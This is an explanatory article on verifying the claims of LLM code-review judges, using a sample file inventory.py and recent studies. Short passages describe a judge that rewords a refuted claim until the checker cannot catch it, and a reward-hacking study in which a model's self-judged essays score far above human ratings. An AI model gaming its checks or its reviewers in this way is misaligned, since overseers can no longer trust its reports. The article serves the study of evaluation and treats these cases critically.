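In later work on proofs, Shao and colleagues began with a similar division of labour. They generated several analyses of each proof to point human reviewers to possible problems, which made labelling faster, and then automated the reviewers' part. Kong and colleagues kept expert judgment as the standard, using 888 expert-labelled proofs for testing and about 2,000 expert annotations for training. In both projects, experts taught or tested the checker, which then checked far more proofs than the experts could have read.

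People disagree too, although clear instructions help. In the HalluJudge study, the two annotators labelled the comments in three rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Both annotators were experienced researchers working from a written definition, so a busy developer might be less consistent.

The wording of the question makes a larger difference. Ball had five annotators assess 500 model outputs. They agreed 63% of the time on an abstract question, such as whether an output was good medical advice, and 85% of the time on whether it recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged reasons to avoid them.

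A developer should give a human reviewer one claim at a time, phrased as a question with a definite answer. "Does any function in this file reject bad input, and on which line?" would quickly lead the reviewer to the relevant line, while "Is this report accurate?" invites an overall impression. The reviewer should also see the code before the second model's opinion, since a fluent explanation can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

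Few teams have enough time for a person to check every claim. A person should check the claims that the second model couldn't settle, much as Shao and colleagues sent some undecided proofs to experts, and those on which repeated checks disagree. Agreement between checks is weak evidence when they all come from the same model, so a person should also look at serious claims that every check has passed. For example, a developer should spend a minute checking a warning of SQL injection before anyone rewrites the query.

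## What checks cannot settle about semantic judgements

Text searches, parsers, tool logs and second readers can settle most of the claims in the report on `inventory.py`. The rest remain unsettled, either because confirming them would take an unlimited search or because people disagree about what the words mean.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it | What confirming it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
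| Absence | "No function validates its input." (D) | One function that does | A full search and an agreed meaning of "validates" |
| Behaviour on every input | "Stock levels never go below zero." | One input that produces a negative level | A proof that covers every input |
| Quality | "The module is hard to maintain." (F) | Nothing, until people agree on a standard | An agreed standard |
| Importance | "The missing docstrings are the main problem." | A problem that people agree is worse | A full list of problems and an agreed ranking |

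### Claims of absence

Line 26 refutes claim D. Without lines 26 and 27, a checker would have to decide whether anything left in the file counts as validation. Line 14 passes each quantity to `int`, which raises an error for "ten". Some programmers would call that validation, others a conversion that happens to fail. Rereading the file wouldn't settle the matter, because whether D is true would depend on which meaning of "validation" the checker used.

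The judge's instructions can define a term in advance, for example as "an explicit test that rejects a bad value", but a search can still miss evidence. The claim "Nothing else calls `find_item`" covers the whole project, and a Python program can build a function's name while it runs, as in `getattr(inventory, "find_" + kind)`. A text search for `find_item` would miss that call even if it covered every file. A checker that finds nothing should therefore report where it looked and that it found no counterexample, which is a weaker result than "supported".

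### Behaviour on every input

Suppose the judge had also written "Stock levels never go below zero" and cited line 26. A developer could run a thousand tests that start from an empty inventory without seeing a negative number. This test starts from a file instead:

```python
from inventory import add_stock, load_items

with open("stock.csv", "w") as f:
    f.write("name,quantity\nbolts,-5\n")

items = load_items("stock.csv")
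print(add_stock(items, "bolts", 3))
```

The code prints `{'bolts': -2}` because `load_items` accepts the −5 and `add_stock` checks only the amount it adds. One such input refutes the claim. If nobody finds one, the developer needs an argument that covers all inputs, and there is a mathematical limit on how far a program can automate producing that argument.

The limit is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, so two programs that give the same results on the same inputs must share them. If $S$ is the set of computable functions with such a property, and $S$ contains some computable functions but not all of them, then no program can take any program $p$ and always answer correctly whether $\varphi_p$, the function $p$ computes, is in $S$.

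An example shows why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a function returns 0 for every input. For any program `task`, someone could write this function and give it to the checker:

```python
def probe(x):
    task()
    return 0
```

`probe` returns 0 for every input exactly when `task` finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that in every case. Similar constructions work for the other properties the theorem covers.

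An LLM judge is a program too, so a better model can't escape the theorem. But the theorem rules out only a checker that always answers and is always right, for every possible program. It leaves plenty of room for useful checks:

- Counting the functions in a file is still possible, because the count is a property of the text and not of what the program computes.
- A person or a program can prove a fact about one particular function, such as that `add_stock` raises an error when the quantity is −1.
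- A developer can test any finite set of inputs, with a time limit on each run.
- A checker can avoid wrong answers if it sometimes answers "don't know".

Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, take the last of these routes or accept some mistakes. A tool is called sound if it covers everything the program could do, so it misses no fault of the kind it checks for. It usually also covers some things the program couldn't do, which leads to false alarms. A simple version tracks the range of each number. In `inventory.py`, it would correctly warn that the sum on line 28 might be negative, because `quantity` is at least zero after line 26 but line 14 can store any whole number. It would also wrongly warn that `n * n` might be negative for a whole number `n`, because it multiplies the two ranges as if they belonged to unrelated numbers.

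Other tools report only the faults they rate as likely, which reduces false alarms but misses some real faults, so if one of these tools gives no warning, that proves little either way. If a sound tool gives no warning, the claim about stock levels is supported, provided the tool models Python accurately. If a sound tool does give a warning, the claim is unverifiable until someone finds an input that breaks it.

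### Quality and importance

No further detail in `inventory.py` will settle claim F, "The module is hard to maintain". Someone who needs a script for an afternoon and a company whose teams will all depend on the module could reasonably disagree about whether 29 lines with two missing docstrings are maintainable.

Peer review of research papers offers the best data on how far experts agree about such claims. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI reviewers that could open the papers' data and code. To separate false criticisms from weak ones, the scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance, and if it was at least marginally significant,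 they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time and on its significance 59.9% of the time. Some of this gap arises because significance had three levels and correctness only two, but agreement corrected for chance was also lower for significance (0.44) than for correctness (0.82).

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
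|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Between a quarter and a third of the AI reviewers' criticisms were correct but not significant enough or not backed by enough evidence. A check for hallucinated claims would pass all of them. It would also rank the top-rated human above GPT-5.2, while the stricter standard in the last column ranks GPT-5.2 higher. The study's rules may partly explain this reversal. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, which left more room for small points.

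Agreement was much lower in *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of criticisms from reviews of papers rejected by NeurIPS, a large AI conference. In a pilot on five reviews, five annotators rated how well founded each criticism was and how subjective it was. Their agreement was 0.13 on one question and 0.18 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper's table and text differ on which figure belongs to which question. The annotators were AI researchers judging papers close to their own field, so a lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the low agreement.

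Ou and colleagues also asked four models, all now old, to find a weakness in claims that human reviewers had criticised. More than 80% of the models' criticisms differed from the reviewers'. These weren't necessarily wrong, but many were generic, such as a complaint that "there is a lack of precise evidence". A few contained plain errors, such as denying that the paper discussed the claim. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) describes a similar pattern in still older models, whose reviews avoided expert-level mistakes by staying superficial and contained no wrong references because they gave none. A judge can likewise pass every factual check by making claims too vague to be false.

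### True claims and a wrong verdict

Suppose another judge approves `inventory.py` and gives these reasons:

- "The file has four functions, and two of them have docstrings."
- "`find_item` passes the name to the query as a parameter."
- "`add_stock` rejects negative quantities."
- "I read the whole file."

The first three claims are true of the file, and the tool log confirms the fourth. The approval is still a mistake if the file is going into a warehouse's stock system, because `load_items` accepts negative quantities and can leave a file open. The report never mentions `load_items`, so it contains no false claim for a checker to find.

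A judge could list every fault accurately and still reach a bad verdict by weighting them wrongly. The right weights depend on what the file is for.

| True finding | In a one-off script | In a warehouse's stock system |
|---|---|---|
| Two functions have no docstring | Trivial | Minor |
| `load_items` can leave a file open | Trivial | Moderate |
| `load_items` accepts negative quantities | Minor, if the owner checks the result | Serious |
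| **Reasonable verdict** | **Approve** | **Request changes** |

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example condensed from a real case. A user asked a coding agent to paste a secret key into the chat. The agent's hidden instructions prohibited it from revealing such keys or mentioning that rule. The agent refused but cited the rule as its reason. An LLM judge had to decide whether the agent had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the agent had refused to reveal secrets, which was true but did not show whether the agent had quoted or paraphrased its instructions.

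One way to catch such cases is to ask separately whether the reasons support the verdict and whether they are enough to justify it. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, had a legal expert do this for ten cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Software had picked out the passages that most influenced a small model's prediction that the court would find a violation. Every passage came straight from the case, so a quotation check would have passed them all, but they differed substantially from the passages legal experts would give as reasons. The model was a simple classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how often an LLM judge justifies its verdict this poorly.

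There is some evidence that judges miss faults more often than they invent them. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, roughly 60–65% of the three best judges' mistakes involved accepting a wrong answer. The larger models in the peer-review study also missed much of what human reviewers criticised. Kim and colleagues estimate that the three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper addressed by 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases.

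Humans and models also weigh faults differently, but the difference doesn't show which group is right. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) reports that complaints about weak comparisons with earlier methods were especially common in the models' reviews, while complaints about the amount of computation required were especially common in the human reviews.

### Grounded comments that developers disliked

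Data from Atlassian show that grounding and usefulness can be only loosely related. From 2,000 comments by the company's automatic code reviewer, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran HalluJudge on the 557 that a developer had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Depending on the model and prompt, 67% to 72% of the comments that passed had a thumbs-up.

That sounds like a good result until one compares it with the 66% of all 557 comments that had a thumbs-up. Passing the check raised the share by six percentage points at most. The published percentages for the prompt that reached 72%, tree of thoughts with GPT-5.1, imply roughly these counts:

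| HalluJudge's result | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share with thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 200 | 78 | 72% |
| Flagged as hallucinated | 170 | 109 | 61% |

The 78 comments in the first row probably include many that were accurate but not worth a developer's time. HalluJudge may have been wrong about some of the 170 in the second row. Others may have been useful even though they met its definition of hallucination, which also covers accurate comments that go beyond the scope of the change. A filter based on this prompt would have hidden almost half of the comments that developers liked.

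A thumbs-up is a rough measure. Some developers may click it out of politeness or because a false warning sounds sensible, and most of the 2,000 comments got no reaction. The abstract's statement that 67% of HalluJudge's assessments align with developers' preferences is also easy to misread, because the figure is an average of two measures, the share of passed comments that developers liked and the share of liked comments that passed. In the table above, HalluJudge and the developers agree on about 55% of comments, which is lower than the agreement would have been if HalluJudge had passed every comment.

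Careful readers can disagree even about whether a comment is grounded. If the two annotators of the 143 hand-labelled comments each marked about 22% as hallucinated, their kappas of 0.78 to 0.84 mean they initially disagreed on about nine comments. A checker can't be clearly right or wrong about a comment when two careful readers using the same written definition disagree about it.

### Breaking a judgement into smaller claims

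A developer can replace F with narrower claims that a checker can test: two functions lack docstrings, no function is longer than six lines, the project has no tests. Peng and colleagues measured how well judges handle claims of this kind. In each of their benchmark's 2,458 cases, the judge has to decide whether a model's work meets one specific requirement. The work is either a long research report or the record of a coding agent, which averages about 49,000 tokens.

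| | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge | 94.7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 89.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

The scores are balanced accuracy, averaged over categories of requirement. The best judges did about as well as individual annotators, measured against labels that people had settled after discussing their disagreements. Peng and colleagues found that the judges mostly erred by accepting work that met only part of the requirement or by adding conditions that the requirement didn't contain, such as particular wording.

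These scores come from requirements that people had already made checkable. The researchers removed requirements that called for personal preference, combined several conditions or lacked necessary information, such as one that asked for the "most up-to-date" facts without giving a date. They dropped about 6% as ambiguous or unverifiable, and those requirements most resemble F.

Splitting also leaves a developer with many small decisions. If a judge gets each of ten requirements right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. Asking about several requirements at once is cheaper but less accurate. On coding records, every model the researchers tested scored lower when it assessed four or five requirements in one call, often by ten points or more.

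Asking separate questions helps less when each answer is still a matter of opinion. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 12 judges to compare pairs of answers on criteria such as relevance, naturalness and safety. Asking about each criterion separately lowered agreement with people by 3.0 points on average when the judges had to give reasons, and made almost no difference when they didn't.

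Even if every narrow claim is correct, someone still has to decide whether together they justify the judgement "hard to maintain" and whether the list omits something more important.

### Asking for a counterexample

A judge that reports a fault can attach a test that shows it, like the one with −5 bolts. This is the strongest of the remedies for claims about behaviour because a developer can run the test without trusting the judge.

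The test shows what the code does, but not whether it should do that. If the warehouse records back orders as negative stock, −2 is correct, and a judge that required an error instead would break a working system. The answer has to come from the specification, if there is one, or from whoever asked for the software.

Failing to find a counterexample is weak evidence, since the judge may have tried only a few easy inputs. No test can show that F is true, though a developer could get better evidence by timing someone new to the module as they make a small change to it.

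### Judging more than once

Repeated judging removes some random errors, but not the mistakes that a model makes every time. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from taking a majority vote of one model's answers came within three to five votes.

Votes from different models could do better if the models made different mistakes. They mostly did on Peng and colleagues' specific requirements, where the errors made by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records.

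The judges' mistakes coincide much more on broader judgements. In Mikhailov and colleagues' comparisons, the five best judges agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28). All five gave the same wrong answer in 8.9% of comparisons, most often on overall quality. Their majority vote scored slightly below the best single judge. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from one human annotator's choice, so some of these unanimous errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

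*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a more extreme example, comparing LLM judges with Jev, the cheap model that Song and colleagues used to check review comments. On the 84 cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Based on their usual scoring habits, the expected rate was only 50.3%. A second opinion may therefore add little in the cases where it is most needed.

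Adding more AI reviewers doesn't help much with omissions either. Kim and colleagues found that two criticisms of the same paper from different AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers.

### Auditing by experts

An expert can consider everything the other remedies leave open, including how much each fault matters and what the judge failed to mention, but this takes a lot of time. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours, or seven to ten minutes per rating. They also worked from a list of criticisms, which an expert looking for what a judge missed would not have.

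Experts' verdicts also vary. Kim and colleagues point to experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two NeurIPS committees independently reviewed the same papers. Each time, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. If human verdicts vary this much, a judge's disagreement with one expert is weak evidence that the judge is wrong. An audit can still give a good estimate of how often a judge invents facts, because experts agree far more often on whether a fact was invented.

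### Does accuracy on facts make a verdict more credible?

Some readers will trust the rest of a report more if it passes every check. There is a sensible case for this, since a judge that quotes the right lines has at least had access to the file, and one that invents a query on line 21 may well be careless elsewhere. Others will object that passing the checks makes the verdict seem more credible than it should, because counting functions takes very different abilities from deciding whether a module is fit for use.

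The disagreement comes down to how often reports with right and wrong verdicts pass the checks:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time, and that 90% of reports with right verdicts pass every check, compared with 60% of reports with wrong verdicts. A pass then raises the chance that the verdict is right from 80% to 86%. If 85% of reports with wrong verdicts pass, the chance rises only to 81%. Failing a check can be more informative. When the pass rate for wrong verdicts is 60%, a failure lowers the chance to 50%.

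Nobody seems to have measured these two rates for judges' reports. One obstacle is that few datasets label errors in a judge's reasoning separately from errors in its verdict. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models reason about security flaws, lacked such labels, so it planted known errors in sound reasoning.

The closest evidence comes from Mikhailov and colleagues, who asked people to write reasons for their own choices and used an entailment model to compare these with the judges' reasons. When judges assessed all the criteria together, their reasons contradicted the human ones more for wrong verdicts (12.9 on a scale of 0 to 100) than for right ones (7.1). Reasons for wrong verdicts also covered less of what people had mentioned (21 to 23, compared with 36 to 39). This suggests that bad reasons and wrong verdicts are somewhat correlated. But a judge's reason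 can contradict a person's without being factually wrong, and the researchers didn't validate these scores against human ratings.

How well an explanation fits its verdict doesn't show whether the verdict is correct. People who read only the explanations for wrong verdicts could tell which answer the judge had chosen in 87% of cases, so most of the explanations clearly supported the wrong choice.

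Readers may also give too much credit to a report that has passed its checks, and passed checks don't draw attention to what the report omits. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read models' reasoning about moral questions, some of it flawed. They noticed omissions less reliably than contradictions or invented details, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error.

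Passing the checks is probably better evidence for a rejection than for an approval, and it is weakest as evidence for a report of no problems. A judge that wrongly rejects `inventory.py` usually has to give a reason, which a checker can often show is false, but it can wrongly approve the file just by overlooking `load_items`.

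## Acting on failed checks and measuring the checker

When a claim in a judge's report fails a check, a developer can delete the claim, return it to the judge with the evidence, discard the report and run the judge again, or pass the claim to a person.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the claim | The evidence contradicts it, and no part is worth saving (B) | A faulty check removes a true complaint |
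| Return it to the judge | The check supplies a definite correction (A) | The judge rewords the claim until it passes |
| Discard the report and judge again | Several claims fail, or the judge had the wrong file | The new report repeats the errors |
| Pass it to a person | The claim is serious, and the checks disagree or can't settle it | It takes too much time to do often |

A claim that a checker couldn't settle hasn't failed the check, so the developer should keep it and mark it as unchecked. *QASecClaw* (2026) applies a similar rule in a system that uses a language model to filter warnings from a security scanner. If the model times out or returns malformed output, the system keeps the whole batch of warnings.

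### Deleting a claim or rewriting it

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared ways of handling failed claims in 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged. A language model checked each claim against the source. One version of the system deleted failed claims, another tried to replace them with source text, and a third had a model rewrite them. If a replacement failed its own check, the system tried a simpler option, with deletion as the last resort. The table shows the verdicts of one of three judges, Llama-3.1-70B.

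| Response | Answers still judged to contain unsupported content | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 100% |
| Deletion | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Source text | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Rewriting | 70.5% | 79.3% |

All three judges ranked the responses in this order, but the percentages mean little. Llama agreed with human annotators on only 21.6% of the answers they had marked as clean, and another judge found fault with more than 94% of the answers in every version.

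Deleting a claim that fails a check can remove something true along with the error. One answer said that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source supported only the prison term. Rewriting the claim kept the prison term, which deletion lost. Deleting claim A would likewise lose the fact that some functions in `inventory.py` lack docstrings.

The checker was a bigger problem because only 40% of its flags were correct, although it caught 86% of the claims that overlapped with errors the annotators had marked. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers in the set. Automatically deleting a claim is reasonable when a parser finds a different count from the one claimed, but a claim flagged by a second model is better marked as doubtful than deleted.

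### Why a repaired claim can be harder to catch

Suppose a developer tells the judge that line 21 doesn't contain the code quoted in claim B. The judge might withdraw the claim, or it might revise it to "`find_item` may be open to SQL injection, depending on where `name` comes from." The revised claim is still false, because the database library treats `name` as data wherever it comes from. But it has no quotation or line number, so a text search can't refute it. The feedback identified the details that had failed, and removing them is easier than rereading the file.

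Repair loops can reward wrong answers that get past the checker. In *KG-Guard* (2026), a system that checks answers against a graph of linked facts, a model receives a list of its flagged answers and revises them until the checker flags nothing or five rounds have passed. The loop ends the same way whether the model has fixed the error or found a wrong answer that the checker misses.

The evidence that this happens to judges' claims is only indirect. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays over five rounds, using scores and advice from the same model prompted as a judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human raters, whose scores fell in the last round. A copy of the judge that saw each essay without the earlier exchange gave scores that stayed close to the human ones. The gap was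 smaller with GPT-4, and with GPT-3.5 it was no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge saw different amounts of the history. These models are old, and judging essay quality differs from checking factual claims. Still, it seems wise to give the checker only the revised claim and the file, without the exchange that led to the revision.

Revision can also fail. *ReFlect* (2026) reports that models asked to reconsider their answers to reasoning problems reached a correct one in only 5% to 16% of cases, whatever form the feedback took. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models that repeatedly checked their own work rejected more and more of their correct answers, and their revisions changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

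Revision worked much better in *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), where models solved problems by writing logic programs. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. A program that fails to run or returns an impossible result probably gives the model something more specific to fix than general criticism does.

A developer should therefore return a claim to the judge only with a specific correction, such as "the parser found four functions: `connect`, `load_items`, `find_item` and `add_stock`". The judge should be free to withdraw the claim, and a revised claim needs a new check suited to its wording.

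Starting again avoids anchoring the judge to its first report. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) tested both approaches on GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. When the checks were unreliable, extra rounds of checking and fixing sometimes lowered accuracy, while generating a new answer with guidance from past mistakes held up better. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) used evidence from checks to produce new candidate answers. This beat choosing among the original answers in nine of 16 comparisons, tied in four and lost in three. When all five original solutions to a programming problem were wrong, the new attempts included a correct one in 15% of cases with one model and 3% with another. A fresh attempt may therefore not improve the report, especially if the judge still lacks the material it needed the first time.

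### Two rules for recomputing the verdict

The judge's verdict on `inventory.py` was "request changes". Claims A to D failed their checks, a test run supported E, and F is a matter of opinion. The developer's rule for handling failed checks determines whether the verdict is kept.

Under a subtraction rule, the developer removes the failed claims and asks whether the rest justify the verdict. E remains, and a file left open after an error is enough reason to request changes to a warehouse's stock system, but not to a script that someone will run once.

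Under a distrust rule, the developer treats the failures as evidence about the judge and discards the report if, say, more than half of its checkable claims fail. Four out of five failed here, so the developer would discard this report.

| Rule | Claims left | Verdict for a stock system | Verdict for a one-off script |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | A–F | Request changes | Request changes |
| Subtraction | E, F | Request changes | Approve |
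| Distrust | None | No verdict | No verdict |

A file with "no verdict" is not approved and still needs a review. Subtraction can also make a verdict harsher. Claim C is in the file's favour, so a judge that had approved the file because "all tests pass" would lose its reason for doing so.

The better rule depends on why the claims failed. A miscount of functions is weak evidence that the judge misunderstood `load_items`. An invented line of SQL and an invented test run are more worrying, because they suggest that the judge wrote what reviews usually contain. Subtracting failed claims also doesn't correct for omissions, such as the judge's failure to mention that `load_items` accepts negative quantities.

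The two rules can work together. E has its own evidence from the test run, so the developer can fix that fault whatever they think of the judge, then have someone else review the rest of the file. Before discarding a report, they should rule out a fault in the checker, since loading the wrong copy of the file could make every claim fail at once. They should also count failures by original claim, so that splitting B into two records doesn't count one invented line twice.

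### How rare errors lower precision

A formula shows how far a checker's precision falls as bad claims become rarer. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are bad, $r$ the checker's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the share of good claims that it flags. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

HalluJudge's test set has 32 hallucinated and 111 sound comments. If HalluJudge's best precision and recall, both 0.85, apply to the hallucinated comments, it would catch about 27 of the 32 and wrongly flag about five of the 111, a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. If a developer hid every flagged comment, about 111 comments would remain, including about five hallucinated ones, so the hallucinated share would fall from 22% to about 4.5%.

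Suppose a better reviewer hallucinates only 1% of its comments. Out of 10,000 comments, 100 are bad and 9,900 are good. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the checker flags 85 bad comments and 446 good ones. Only 16% of its flags are correct, and it hides about five good comments for every bad one.

As explained earlier, the figures Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report look more like averages over both kinds of comment. If they are, the filter is weaker, as the right-hand column shows.

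| | 0.85 applies to hallucinated comments | 0.85 is an average over all comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated comments caught, out of 32 | 27 | 18–23 |
| Good comments lost, out of 111 | 5 | 7–13 |
| Share hallucinated after filtering | 4.5% | 8–12% |
| Precision if 1% of comments are hallucinated | 16% | 6–8% |

A stricter threshold can raise a checker's precision, but the checker then usually misses more errors. *The Formalism Trap* (2026) describes a program that predicts when an LLM evaluator has failed. At its default threshold, the program caught 71% of the failures, but only 29% of its flags were correct. A much stricter threshold raised precision to 91%, with one false alarm among 4,104 sound records. At that precision, one false alarm means the program made only about ten correct flags.

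### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company uses LLM judges that each check the tools' output for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise, and analysts review what the judges flag. When a second model re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from a six-month period, it did not confirm 94% of them. An upgrade to a judge's underlying model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to spend time establishing that only the measurement had changed.

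The team made three changes to 21 of these evaluators:

- **Panels:** most evaluators now run the same judge three to five times and flag a case only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so a sound case usually costs little more than one run.
- **Choice of model:** the team picked a judge model for each evaluator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suited many judgements about tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 suited checks of structure and mathematics.
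- **Softer rubrics:** the judge should fail only clear and serious cases. The old rubric for flattery counted three phrases of praise close together as a failure. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also be obviously excessive and crowd out the teaching.

They measured the results on 2,482 synthetic cases, and planted 570 severe failures to check that the softer evaluators still caught them.

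| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted failures caught, range across evaluators | 73–100% | 100% |

The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team used fixed rules to help label the earlier flags and labelled the later ones entirely by hand. They also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so the precision may be lower on new cases.

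The perfect score on planted failures is weaker evidence than it looks because the team kept a planted case only if people and several LLM judges agreed that it was a failure. This removed the cases that judges were most likely to miss. One evaluator also had only 12 planted cases, so its perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

Rubric edits seem to have helped most, though the team didn't test each change separately on every evaluator. On three evaluators, moving from one run to a panel of three cut flags by about 40% on average, which is useful but far short of the overall 98% reduction.

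### Errors that every run makes

A unanimous panel removes errors that vary from run to run. If a judge wrongly fails a sound case 30% of the time, five independent runs will all fail it only 0.2% of the time ($0.3^5$). But requiring unanimity also misses more real faults. If the judge catches a real fault 90% of the time, five independent runs will all catch it only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$).

Repeating a check doesn't remove errors that every run makes. At MagicSchool, the evaluator that looked for unanswered requests flagged 20 cases in all five runs, and manual inspection found that all 20 were false alarms. A table caption in the paper calls these flags correct, but that can't be right. The team confirmed 30 other flags as correct, so if these 20 were also correct, at most 38 of the 88 flags could be false, but the team counted 45.

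*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives another example, from a search for security flaws. Ten AI agents reviewing OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, all confirmed a supposed flaw that would let an attacker decrypt messages by observing how the library responded to altered ones. Another agent compiled the library and ran three test cases. The two cases with the wrong key returned identical values, so the attacker would have had no difference to observe. The reviewers had all made the same false assumption about how the library handles altered messages.

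Unanimous rejections can be wrong too. Agents in the same project dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a 174 MB file. An agent with a different task then found a 4.8 KB file that triggered it, and the flaw later received an official vulnerability number. In both cases, a new kind of evidence showed that the reviewers' shared conclusion was wrong. Both cases were selected from one person's project, so they don't show how often unanimous reviewers are wrong.

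### Planting false claims in reports

To measure a checker's recall, a developer needs claims known to be false. They can create these by altering some of the claims in reports that someone has confirmed, then run the checker on all the claims. Recall is the share of altered claims it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered claims it flags.

| True claim about `inventory.py` | Planted false claim | Check that should catch it |
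|---|---|---|
| "The file has four functions." | "The file has five functions." | Parser |
| "I read the whole file." | "I read the whole file and ran the tests." | Tool log |
| "`load_items` leaves the file open if parsing fails." | "`load_items` leaves the file open if the path doesn't exist." | Execution |
| "`add_stock` rejects negative quantities." | "`add_stock` accepts any whole number." | Execution or second model |

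Each planted claim needs an entry in an answer key. *CiteCheck* (2026), which plants false references in scientific text, stores the original reference, the altered version and a description of every change.

Planting one kind of fault at a time also helps. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) plants five kinds of citation error in legal briefs. To create a wrong page reference, it picks another page from the same court opinion, so a checker can't catch the error just by checking whether the case exists. It also balances the five kinds, because some citations can't hold every kind of error.

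The planted errors should be plausible. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. In the smaller tests, it found nine of 12 absurd insertions, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", but only six of 12 reversals of meaning, such as "fragile" for "robust". The numbers are small, but a checker that catches only absurd claims would do little against a judge whose false claims sound like ordinary review comments.

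In Parekh and colleagues' largest test, the model found only four of 144 planted errors and reported absurdities that appear in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel". A text search would have rejected these. The researchers emphasise the size of the batches, but the "large" batches had eight papers each, only one more than a small batch in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. They acknowledge that the model may never have read the papers, because it had to fetch them from web addresses. A developer testing a checker should confirm that it received the file before drawing conclusions from its score.

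A flag on an unaltered claim also needs a second look, because the original claim may have been wrong all along.

Even plausible planted claims may differ from a judge's real mistakes. In *SAFE* (2026), adding difficult real failures to a checking model's training data improved results by 2.9 points on average over training on planted errors alone. A test set should therefore include some of the judge's own hallucinated claims, labelled by people. Because test sets usually contain a much higher share of false claims than real reports do, the developer should recompute precision from the test's recall and false-alarm rate, using the base rate in real reports.

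### Cheap checks first

The nine records from the report on `inventory.py` suggest an order for the checks.

| Order | Check | Rough cost per claim | Records it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text search, parser, tool log | Milliseconds | A1, A2, B1, B2, C1 |
| 2 | Running the code | Seconds or minutes, plus an isolated environment | C2, E |
| 3 | Second model | About a cent | D |
| 4 | Person | Several minutes | F, and whatever is left |

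The checks that take the least compute settle five of the nine records. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) gives an idea of their speed from a different setting, where programs checked the steps of a model's reasoning. Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds, and the checks found a fault in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model.

Program checks can be more precise as well as cheaper, as Tileria and colleagues found with their Android checker.

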